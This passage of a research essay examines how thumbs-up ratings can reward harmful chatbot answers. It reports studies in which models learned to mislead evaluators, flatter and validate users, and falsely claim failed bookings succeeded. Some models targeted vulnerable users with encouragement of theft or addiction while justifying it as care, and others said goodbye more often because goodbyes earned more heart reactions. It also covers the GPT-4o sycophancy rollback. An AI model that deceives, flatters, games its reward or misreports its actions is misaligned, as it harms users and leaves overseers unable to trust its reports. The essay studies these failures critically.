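Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Before training, wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, and the code was harder to read. Wen and colleagues concluded that training on human approval can teach a model to mislead people without anyone intending it.

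Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim. The rise after training is therefore weak evidence about what happens when developers train on approval.

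The figures from before training depend much less on the disputed code and are more useful here. Paid evaluators who were looking for errors and had the passage or a working program in front of them approved 30% to 47% of wrong responses. The exact rates are specific to difficult tasks and now-obsolete models, but most chatbot users have less reason to look for errors than these evaluators did.

### What users do catch

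Users still catch many errors. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 81% said that a chatbot had given them false or inaccurate information in the previous 30 days. When code failed, the Google programmers in Nam and colleagues' study pasted the error messages back into the chat. Errors are harder to notice when a program runs but gives wrong results, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators found.

Knowledge also helps people resist wrong answers. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and estimated that a model could talk people out of a correct answer 82% of the time when they had been 50% confident in it, and 60% of the time when they had been 90% confident. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade, but most were undergraduates and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about experts such as a pharmacist reading about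 methotrexate. Participants who liked effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

Experts might therefore act as lookouts for everyone else. Suppose 10,000 people receive the same wrong dose, 1% of them are clinicians who spot it, and 2% of those clinicians rate the answer. The developer would receive two well-informed complaints, and one could be enough if it came with a clear comment. (The figures are invented.)

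Ratings from users who know the subject work best for catching errors that appear no matter who asks. Clinicians may seldom ask a chatbot about a dose they already know, and when they do, they may word the question differently from a patient and get a different answer. Users who spot an error also may not rate the answer down, since some people who recognise a false answer still prefer it to a refusal.

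### Whether better models leave errors that are harder to see

As models improve, developers may remove the obvious errors first, because users complain about them and testers find them easily. Suppose an old model makes 100 errors in 10,000 answers, 60 of them obvious, and its successor makes 30 errors in the same number of answers, 6 of them obvious. If users complain only about obvious errors, complaints fall by 90% while errors fall by 70%, so the ratings exaggerate the improvement. The share of errors that nobody reports also doubles, from 40% to 80%.

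Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that AI search tools had answered badly on a public comparison site, but newer models answered most of them correctly. They wrote five of their six questions themselves, relying on details that are easy to miss. One asked which country has the most forest per person. Chatbots sometimes answered French Guiana, which has more forest per person than any country but is a French territory. Few users would notice that mistake without looking it up.

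Jones and colleagues' results give some further support. When arguing for a false answer, GPT-4.5 conceded that the participant was right in 4.6% of conversations on the questions that the researchers later reused with GPT-5. GPT-5 never conceded, probably because it follows instructions more closely, so the comparison may not apply to mistakes that a model makes by accident. GPT-5 also flattered participants much less often (in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5), and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

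A more accurate model may also make users less watchful. In the third experiment, the 67% who followed the helpful advisor all gave up a correct answer for a false one, after learning from feedback that the advisor was reliable. Users of a chatbot that is nearly always right learn to trust it in much the same way.

Better models could also help users find errors, for example by checking another model's answer. None of these experiments measured how often users noticed accidental mistakes by successive models, so it is uncertain how much harder it is to notice the errors that better models still make.

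## Why harmful answers can get good ratings

A user may like an answer even after noticing a fault in it. For example, a man might ask a chatbot whether he was right to skip his brother's wedding. He may see that the reply takes his side without considering his brother's, and still be glad of it. If he rates the reply at all, he will probably click thumbs-up.

Users are unlikely to disapprove of a harmful answer in at least four cases. The harm may be pleasant, as with flattery. It may come later, as when a student who gets help with every essay never learns to write one. It may fall on someone else. Or the user may have wanted the harmful help, as when someone asks how to secretly track a former partner. In the last two cases, users may even give the worst answers a thumbs-up, because the most damaging answer can also be the most useful to them.

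### Preferring a doubtful answer to none

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 18 general-knowledge questions with prepared responses to 599 American adults. Some answers were true and some were hallucinations the researchers had generated for the experiment. Four of the five groups also saw two or four refusals, such as "I'm unable to answer that question." Participants separately rated their satisfaction with every response and the accuracy of every answer, from 1 to 5.

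Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then hallucinations, then refusals. Hallucinations scored about 3 for satisfaction, while refusals without an explanation scored just over 1.2, close to the lowest possible rating. Yet participants rated the hallucinations 0.8 points less accurate than the true answers. Giving a reason for a refusal, such as a lack of relevant information, raised satisfaction to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made no reliable difference when they were more frequent.

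These results show that doubt about an answer's accuracy may not be enough to make people rate it below a refusal. This doesn't mean that people like answers they know to be false. The hallucinations' average accuracy rating works out at about 3.1, just above the middle of the scale, so many participants probably thought the answers might be right. Participants also lost nothing if an answer was wrong.

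Participants' overall opinion of the system did not depend on whether it sometimes refused. Refusing lowered only the ratings of individual responses, which are what thumbs buttons usually collect. A developer who compared thumbs ratings for two versions of a model might therefore favour the one that guesses instead of refusing, even if users thought equally well of both.

### Flattery and validation

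*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how common sycophancy is, how it affects people's judgement and how much they like it. The researchers first tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts. When users asked for everyday advice, the models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

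Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants then compared replies that endorsed the user's behaviour with replies that criticised it. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had found them at fault. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of the endorsing replies, in points on seven-point scales.

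| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
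| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The endorsing replies made people less willing to apologise or change their behaviour, but people rated these replies more highly. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

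Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They may have had little reason to think otherwise, since the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

One of the experiments also showed that a lower rating doesn't always mean less influence. The researchers gave participants the same replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People trusted the replies labelled as AI-written less and rated their quality lower, but those replies affected their judgement of the dispute just as much.

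The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. The difference in ratings may come partly from people disliking criticism. The researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they later made peace. In the live chats, the chatbot had only the participant's side of the conflict, so some participants may have deserved its support.

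However, more flattery does not always bring better ratings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, and one was told to be strongly sycophantic. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the version without special instructions 60%, and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

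Two hundred people then each talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether to make a four-day working week standard. People who used the accuracy-first version rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for those who used the ordinary one. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly differently from the ordinary version on satisfaction, respect or trust.

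If thumbs ratings follow the same pattern, they would fall when a model was changed to be more accurate, and might not reveal an update that made a model abandon most of its correct answers under pressure. The evidence is limited, because each version had only about 50 participants and the researchers measured accuracy on different questions from the ones people discussed. They also could not separate agreement from tone, so participants may have disliked how the accuracy-first version expressed disagreement.

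### How Claude's users rated distorting conversations

These experiments used survey scales, but *Who's in Charge?* examined actual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They counted a value judgement as distorted if it was not authentically the user's own, and an action as distorted if it did not fit the user's values. Because a transcript rarely shows someone's values or what they did next, the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion, using Claude Opus 4.5 to rate each conversation from "none" to "severe".

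Of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, which made this the most common severe risk. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software. The risk to beliefs most often came from Claude validating what the user already thought. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were watching them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED".

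The researchers then applied the same classification to more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average across all rated interactions. This was true for distortion of beliefs, value judgements and actions. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so it isn't simply a result of users rating relationship advice more favourably than code.

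Some conversations also contained signs that a distortion had actually occurred. When users had apparently adopted false beliefs, the positivity rate was still above average. These users mostly went on believing them, and so had no reason to complain. The rate was well below average when users appeared to have made judgements or taken actions that went against their values. These users often expressed regret, as when people sent messages that Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me".

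This contrast partly results from how the researchers identified the cases. A user who writes "you've opened my eyes" shows signs of having adopted a belief and is also likely to click thumbs-up, while a user who expresses regret is likely to click thumbs-down. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how often each kind of harm earns approval, but better evidence that users can be pleased with a conversation that has misled them.

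The researchers note two further limits. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so a thumbs-up may be for something other than the distorting reply, and there is no record of how the same users would have rated a reply that challenged them. Conversation length may also matter, because many of the worst conversations ran to dozens of exchanges, and people who stay that long probably already like the chatbot. The researchers reasonably infer only that the positivity rates should have been lower if users had found these distortions obvious and unpleasant.

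Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models favoured distorting responses. They generated 360 prompts, such as requests for a moral verdict, that were designed to elicit these responses. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt from Claude Sonnet 4.5, then used the preference model to select the best one from increasingly large groups. If the preference model had favoured distorting responses, their share of the selected responses would have risen as the groups grew.

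The share of distorting replies barely changed. Anthropic had trained this preference model to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset any tendency to favor validation, but the model did not reliably favor replies that avoided distortion. The result is uncertain because the automated grader sometimes gave different labels to responses with no apparent difference. A developer who trained only on thumbs ratings would not have the honesty and harmlessness criteria to offset a preference for validation.

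### Costs that come later

Users give most ratings within minutes of an answer, when they can feel the effort it saved them but cannot yet see any later harm. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that required more effort at the start. In the study, conducted at Microsoft Research, 297 American workers wrote two business briefs with the help of GPT-5.3. For the first brief, about half used a version that made them specify their reader and goal and divide up the task before it wrote a draft. The others used an ordinary chat window, and everyone used one for the second brief.

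The more demanding assistant led to better briefs. A language model scored them 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale, and human raters found an advantage of 0.44 points in a sample of 107 briefs. The advantage remained in the second brief, when nobody had the extra help. Three days later, 65% of those who had used the demanding version could recall the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others. Yet users of the demanding version had rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale, felt less in control and reported more mental effort.

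Participants who used the demanding assistant may have had good reason to rate it lower. They spent 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others, and might not have thought the improvement was worth the extra time. The study was not preregistered, and only 159 people answered the recall questions. It also did not show that the ordinary assistant harmed anyone. But if ratings can fail to reflect a benefit that takes effort, they could also fail to reflect what users lose when an assistant spares them that effort.

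Some studies of students have found such a loss. Kewenig and colleagues cite large field studies in which students tended to do better work while they had AI help but worse in closed-book exams. But they also cite a study in which people who practised with AI-written examples later wrote better cover letters without help, and another which found no significant effect on grades when ChatGPT arrived at a large American university. Students who do learn less may find out in an exam weeks after they rated the homework help.

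Dependence is even harder to detect from ratings, because it can build up over hundreds of answers that are each harmless. In *Who's in Charge?*, some users consulted Claude before almost every action and asked questions such as "should I shower or eat first". A sensible answer to that question deserves a thumbs-up. The problem is the user's need to ask, and a rating of one answer or conversation can't show how that need has grown over months. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, users had no other working support or had rejected it, so few people may have been around to notice.

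### Harm to people outside the conversation

Some answers help the user but harm someone else. Suppose a landlord asks for a letter that will persuade a tenant to leave, and the chatbot writes a convincing one that misstates the tenant's rights. The landlord clicks thumbs-up, and the rating correctly records that the letter did what the landlord wanted. A more persuasive letter is more likely to get a thumbs-up, but it also does more harm to the tenant, who cannot rate it.

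In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the other person in the dispute was in a similar position. When a chatbot endorsed a participant's behaviour, the other person was less likely to get an apology, while the chatbot got a better rating. The effect in the live chats was about half a point on a seven-point scale, which is small for one dispute but could add up across the many people who ask chatbots for personal advice.

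Sharma and colleagues found more direct examples in real use. Claude sometimes told users that their partner was "narcissistic" or "toxic" and that they should leave. In other conversations it wrote out the full text of romantic messages, told users how many hours to wait before sending them, and suggested psychological manipulation tactics. The potentially distorted beliefs were most often about other people's thoughts and feelings, which Claude had no way to check.

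Some of the partners probably were abusive, and in those cases a clear, harsh verdict may have helped the user get away. But a user who left a decent partner because of a one-sided account would probably be grateful too, so we can't tell the two cases apart from a thumbs-up.

### When the user wanted the harmful help

Users who want harmful help tend to penalize a model for refusing and reward it for complying. For example, Liu and colleagues saw users praise compliance in public chat logs, although in one of their two collections the prompts behind complaints were also slightly more toxic.

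For requests of this kind, the positivity rate can rise as the model becomes more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to track a partner in secret and the model refuses 900 of them. If 10% of users rate the reply, and they always approve of getting what they asked for, the developer receives 10 thumbs-ups and 90 thumbs-downs, a positivity rate of 10%. Suppose an update then makes the model comply half the time. The positivity rate for these requests rises to 50%, while the number of harmful answers rises from 100 to 500. (The figures are invented.)

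Developers could still use the thumbs-up to help find harmful answers. An automated tool could pick out conversations on dangerous subjects, and reviewers could start with the ones that users had rated thumbs-up. That rating suggests that the model complied and that the user found the answer usable. Some of these users will have had good reasons for asking, such as wanting to find a tracking device on their own car, so a reviewer would still have to read the conversation.

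Ratings from other people would not necessarily correct the problem. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to different kinds of refusal, asked participants what the chatbot should have done. The way the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in their answers, and the user's intent explained only 0.04%. Participants also rated direct refusals far below full compliance.

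Developers therefore need something other than the user to judge the request, such as the language model Peng and colleagues used. *Who's in Charge?* cannot show how often users approve of harmful help, because the researchers screened out conversations in which users showed malicious intent.

### When approval is evidence of benefit

A defender of ratings could reply that people often have good reasons to want support or to let someone else decide. A grieving person may need comfort more than criticism. Someone writing in a second language may be right to send a chatbot's message word for word. On this view, a thumbs-up is the user's judgement of what helped them, and a developer who overrules it is being paternalistic.

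*Who's in Charge?* accepts part of this argument. It says that deference is not a problem in itself, and compares the loss of some skills to no longer navigating by the stars after getting GPS. It also gives the example of a doctor, who has great power over what a patient believes and which treatments they can get, but may use it entirely in the patient's interest. The paper flagged conversations that had the potential for distortion, many of which may have done no harm. It also acknowledges that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

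A user's approval is good evidence that an answer helped when the user can judge the benefit. Users know better than anyone else whether a message comforted them or saved them an hour. Approval is weaker evidence when it depends on a mistake about what they received. Some participants in Cheng and colleagues' study thought the model had given them an objective view when it had only echoed their own. They may have approved because they wanted an impartial opinion. If so, discounting their approval is not paternalistic, because they did not get one.

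The defence also covers only harm to the user. A man who missed his brother's wedding can choose support over criticism, but if that support leads him not to apologise, he can't decide for his brother that the apology didn't matter.

### Data that would separate benefit from harm

To find out whether a good rating reflects a benefit, a developer needs information that the user did not have when they gave it. The table gives one possible measurement for each kind of harm.

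| Kind of harm | What to measure | Result suggesting benefit | Result suggesting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery or validation | The user's rating before and after seeing the facts or the other person's account | Approval stays the same | Approval falls |
| Dependence or lost learning | Performance without the chatbot weeks later, in randomly assigned groups | Users do as well as the comparison group or better | Users do worse |
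| Harm to someone else | The other person's account of what happened | Both people think the outcome was fair | Only the user is satisfied |
| Harmful help the user wanted | An independent judgement of the request and answer | The answer served a legitimate purpose at little risk | The answer made a harmful act easier |

Random assignment matters because people who choose a flattering or undemanding assistant may differ from those who don't. Developers already assign users at random in A/B tests, so they could follow up with a small sample from each group a month later and ask, for example, whether they had followed the advice and would do so again. Sharma and colleagues also recommend randomised trials, along with interviews and analysis of several conversations with the same user.

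Follow-up is difficult. When Kewenig and colleagues invited participants back after three days, about half did not answer the recall questions, despite the chance to win a cash reward. Response rates after a month would probably be lower, and the people who reply might be those who feel most strongly about the outcome.

Harm to others is even harder to measure, because a developer cannot contact a user's brother or tenant without exposing a private conversation. Researchers could instead recruit both people in a dispute, let one consult a chatbot, and later ask each separately how the dispute ended.

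## What happens when ratings are used to train and approve a model

Ratings can miss harmful answers even when they don't influence the model. Training the model to earn good ratings makes them less useful as a warning, because training changes which faults remain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose 15% of a chatbot's responses are faulty: 5% are garbled, 5% are plausible but wrong, and 5% flatter the user. Users who rate a sound answer give it a thumbs-up 60% of the time, and they treat the plausible wrong answers the same way because they can't tell the difference. They dislike garbled answers and enjoy flattery. The developer then trains the model to produce responses that users are likely to approve of. The table shows the effect. (The figures are invented.)

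| Type of response | Thumbs-ups among ratings | Share of responses before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60% | 85% | 66.9% |
| Garbled | 10% | 5% | 0.03% |
| Plausible but wrong | 60% | 5% | 3.9% |
| Flattering | 80% | 5% | 29.1% |

The positivity rate rises from 58.5% to 65.8%, while the share of faulty responses more than doubles, from 15% to 33%. The ratings also become worse at detecting faults. If users rated every response, they would give a thumbs-down to half of the faulty ones before training, but only 22% afterwards.

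The calculation uses a standard formula for reinforcement learning that keeps the new model close to the old one:

new share of a response ∝ old share × e^(β × reward)

Here the reward is the chance of a thumbs-up, and β, which is 10 in the example, measures how hard the developer pushes for reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to work out when training makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. When β is small, this happens if responses that agree get a higher average reward than responses that correct the user. When β is large, a few agreeing responses with exceptionally high rewards can be enough, even if corrections get a higher average reward.

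The increase also depends on the original model. If the model agrees with a false belief in a share *p* of its responses, the change is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), so training causes little increase in a model that almost never agrees. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. To avoid penalising justified agreement, a developer would need a way to recognise false beliefs, which thumbs ratings do not provide.

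Using ratings to approve the release as well makes the problem worse. An A/B test based on thumbs mainly checks whether training achieved its goal, and gives little evidence of whether the goal was a good one. Ratings would still detect faults unrelated to training, such as a server error that cuts answers short.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early controlled demonstration of how far this can go. They simulated the users, because repeatedly releasing a harmful model to real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. Their procedure had five steps:

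1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, such as a person asking for help with gambling.
2. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, replied to a sample of them.
3. Another language model played the user and scored each reply from 1 to 10.
4. The researchers treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-downs.
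5. A training algorithm made the model more likely to write responses like those with a thumbs-up and less likely to write responses like those with a thumbs-down.

They then repeated the process with the updated model until the scores stopped rising. The table describes the four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What the simulated user wanted | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
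| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as drinking, theft or violence | Encourage the urge, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | A flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking, which always failed without the user seeing the error | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky action | Help deciding whether to do something such as start smoking or skip medication | Leave out the drawbacks so that the user would go ahead |
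| Politics | An opinion on a disputed subject | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

Before this training, the model behaved well in most of these conversations, although it already tended to agree with users about politics and sometimes gave bad advice on risky actions. It learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was considering taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to avoid being noticed. The researchers found similar changes in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one over three times the size of the Llama model.

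Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of these situations were unrealistic. A real booking tool doesn't fail every time, and the simulated users who took a risky action always had a good experience and rated the chatbot highly. The models are also now obsolete. The experiment therefore shows what training on ratings can produce, but not how often it would happen in a commercial product.

### Harm aimed at a few users

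Most real people would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of simulated user. Users whose background notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot approved of harmful encouragement, while those described as independent did not.

The model learned to distinguish vulnerable users from others. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, it encouraged their harmful urges and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would disappear if the vulnerable group were even smaller.

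The model learned to target vulnerable users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In one version, half the users were vulnerable and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned to encourage harm in people who liked red but not in those who liked blue. In another version, the model received no distinguishing notes and had to judge from the conversation. Its targeting was less accurate, with harmful behaviour in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

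Average ratings would not reveal this. Suppose 70% of ratings are positive, and training raises that share to 95% among the vulnerable 2% of users. The overall share becomes 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 95% = 70.5%. An alarm for falling ratings would not go off, and a developer who noticed the half-point rise would take it for a small improvement. Breaking the ratings down by type of user would help only if the developer treated an unusually large rise as a reason to read the conversations.

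Paid annotators are less exposed to this kind of targeting. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its response, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. But users reveal a lot about themselves in the conversation they are rating, and a chatbot with a memory feature may have much more information about them.

### Safety training and filtering

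In one of two attempts to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm, Williams and colleagues mixed examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. This had little effect on the therapy model, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have believed that the safety training had worked.

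The tests were poor at finding the problem. Training on user feedback often left test scores unchanged, even when every simulated user was vulnerable. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the therapy model scored the same as the original model.

The other approach used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political conversations, the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline examples that the filter let through.

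In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filter did not flag this as harmful, and users probably wouldn't either, because someone who decides to stay at home has no missing reservation to discover and complain about.

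The researchers also had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A reviewer checking this reasoning for bad intent would often have found apparent concern for the user's welfare.

### Meta's test with real users

Commercial developers usually combine ratings with other reward signals, which may limit the damage. Han and colleagues tested this on the public at Meta, in a live A/B comparison of their three versions, which differed only in the weight given to heart reactions.

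| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users normally gave a heart to about one response in a thousand, so the 28% rise is about 280 extra hearts per million responses. Safety scores also fell by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts. Han and colleagues are therefore generous in saying that the training maintained helpfulness and safety, at least for the version with the 28% gain.

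The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the reward. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The trained models said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. One user who typed gibberish got a warm farewell after every message.

The researchers noticed this by reading responses. They could not have detected it from the share of responses that received hearts, because the version that said goodbye most often also received the most hearts. Its largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where flattery and dependence are a particular concern.

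Han and colleagues' heart predictor also penalised justified refusals, and their attempt to filter out the examples responsible made little difference. The predictor was excellent at forecasting what users would like. Across ten earlier versions of the model, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in how often users gave hearts. The researchers recommend using it only alongside separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because it mainly measures positive tone.

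The changes they found, mostly a more cheerful tone and unnecessary goodbyes, were far milder than the lies and encouragement of theft in the simulations. The helpfulness and safety rewards may have prevented worse changes, though the averages could also have hidden harm to a few users.

### How much sycophancy comes from human preferences

Two recent studies suggest that training on human preferences, which researchers often blame for sycophancy, is only part of the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly published models at each stage of training. Developers usually train a model to imitate examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, before they train it on preferences. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training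 raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge how far each response in three sets of preference data agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. People chose the response that agreed more with the user more often than the one that agreed less. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a collection of crowdworkers' choices, 8.6 in votes by users of the comparison site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in choices by annotators from five countries. Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right.

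When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 among the crowdworkers and −2.3 among the international annotators. On Chatbot Arena it was also about twice as large for high-stakes claims as for low-stakes ones. These exceptions matter for thumbs ratings because Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, which makes them the closest of the three groups to people clicking thumbs. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who similarly thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response.

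Neither study tested training on thumbs ratings from a live chatbot. Yang and colleagues' findings make it unlikely that ratings are the original source of most sycophancy. They are less informative about why a deployed model might suddenly become more sycophantic after an update, as ChatGPT did in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI had already released several updates to its personality and helpfulness, each of which combined many small changes. The April update introduced new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs.

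The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour raised safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional dependence. The table gives the dates from the longer account the company published on 2 May.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
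| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Staff monitor early use and internal signals, including user feedback |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to reduce the sycophancy |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |

The checks before release had given conflicting results. Results on the fixed test sets, including those for behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not made their work part of the release process. The small group of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt"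 slightly off.

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update because users had responded positively, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". Lambert argues that the mistake is easy to understand, since AI researchers are used to trusting numbers over impressions and OpenAI had many numbers that looked good. He also rejects the popular theory that the company made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose.

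Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, using interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had narrowed many candidates to the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then tested these with users. A version that staff called HH stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it every day.

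The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in exaggerated language. Three employees told the reporters that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team didn't record the problem as a formal test result, but the employees' account suggests that the warning was more specific than OpenAI implied.

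The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it measured whether users liked the model, and OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked. The result confirmed that the training had worked. The testers, by contrast, compared the responses with OpenAI's written principles for its models, which already included avoiding sycophancy.

### What caused the fault

OpenAI stated as fact that it had added the thumbs-based reward alongside other changes and that the resulting model was more sycophantic. It was less certain how these were connected. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that in combination they may have contributed to sycophancy. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

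OpenAI also reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. They did not test OpenAI's update, but their results make it plausible that memory contributed to its sycophancy.

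Other accounts put more of the blame on ratings. OpenAI's shorter initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said without qualification that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI's teams had traced the problem to giving too much weight to conversations that users liked. Lambert suggests that when a developer combines several rewards, training tends to improve whichever is easiest to raise, and that user approval may have been the easiest.

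The ratings probably contributed, since they favour agreement and OpenAI named them as a likely cause. How much they contributed is unknown. To find out, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical versions with and without the thumbs-based reward, as Meta did with hearts, and it has not published such a comparison.

It is also unclear how new the practice was. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI, which had collected thumbs data for years, had apparently not used it this way before. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes learning from thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company shapes its models. The new element may have been the use of thumbs ratings as a separate reward signal, or only the weight given to that signal.

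### Ratings or public complaints

The case for ratings is that they are often right and that feedback after release helped expose the fault. In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI still called the thumbs signal useful because a thumbs-down usually indicates a real problem. Staff also monitored user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend, and by Sunday the company had decided to act. On this view, the A/B test was too small or too crude to catch the fault, and the feedback system worked once everyone had the update.

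But "user feedback" could mean thumbs ratings, written reports or posts on social media, and OpenAI didn't give the ratings for those days in either of its posts. The public evidence points mostly to complaints made outside the rating buttons. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that ChatGPT's most vocal users hated the update and complained "right away". Willison called it a big story on 30 April and said several journalists had already contacted him about it. OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this".

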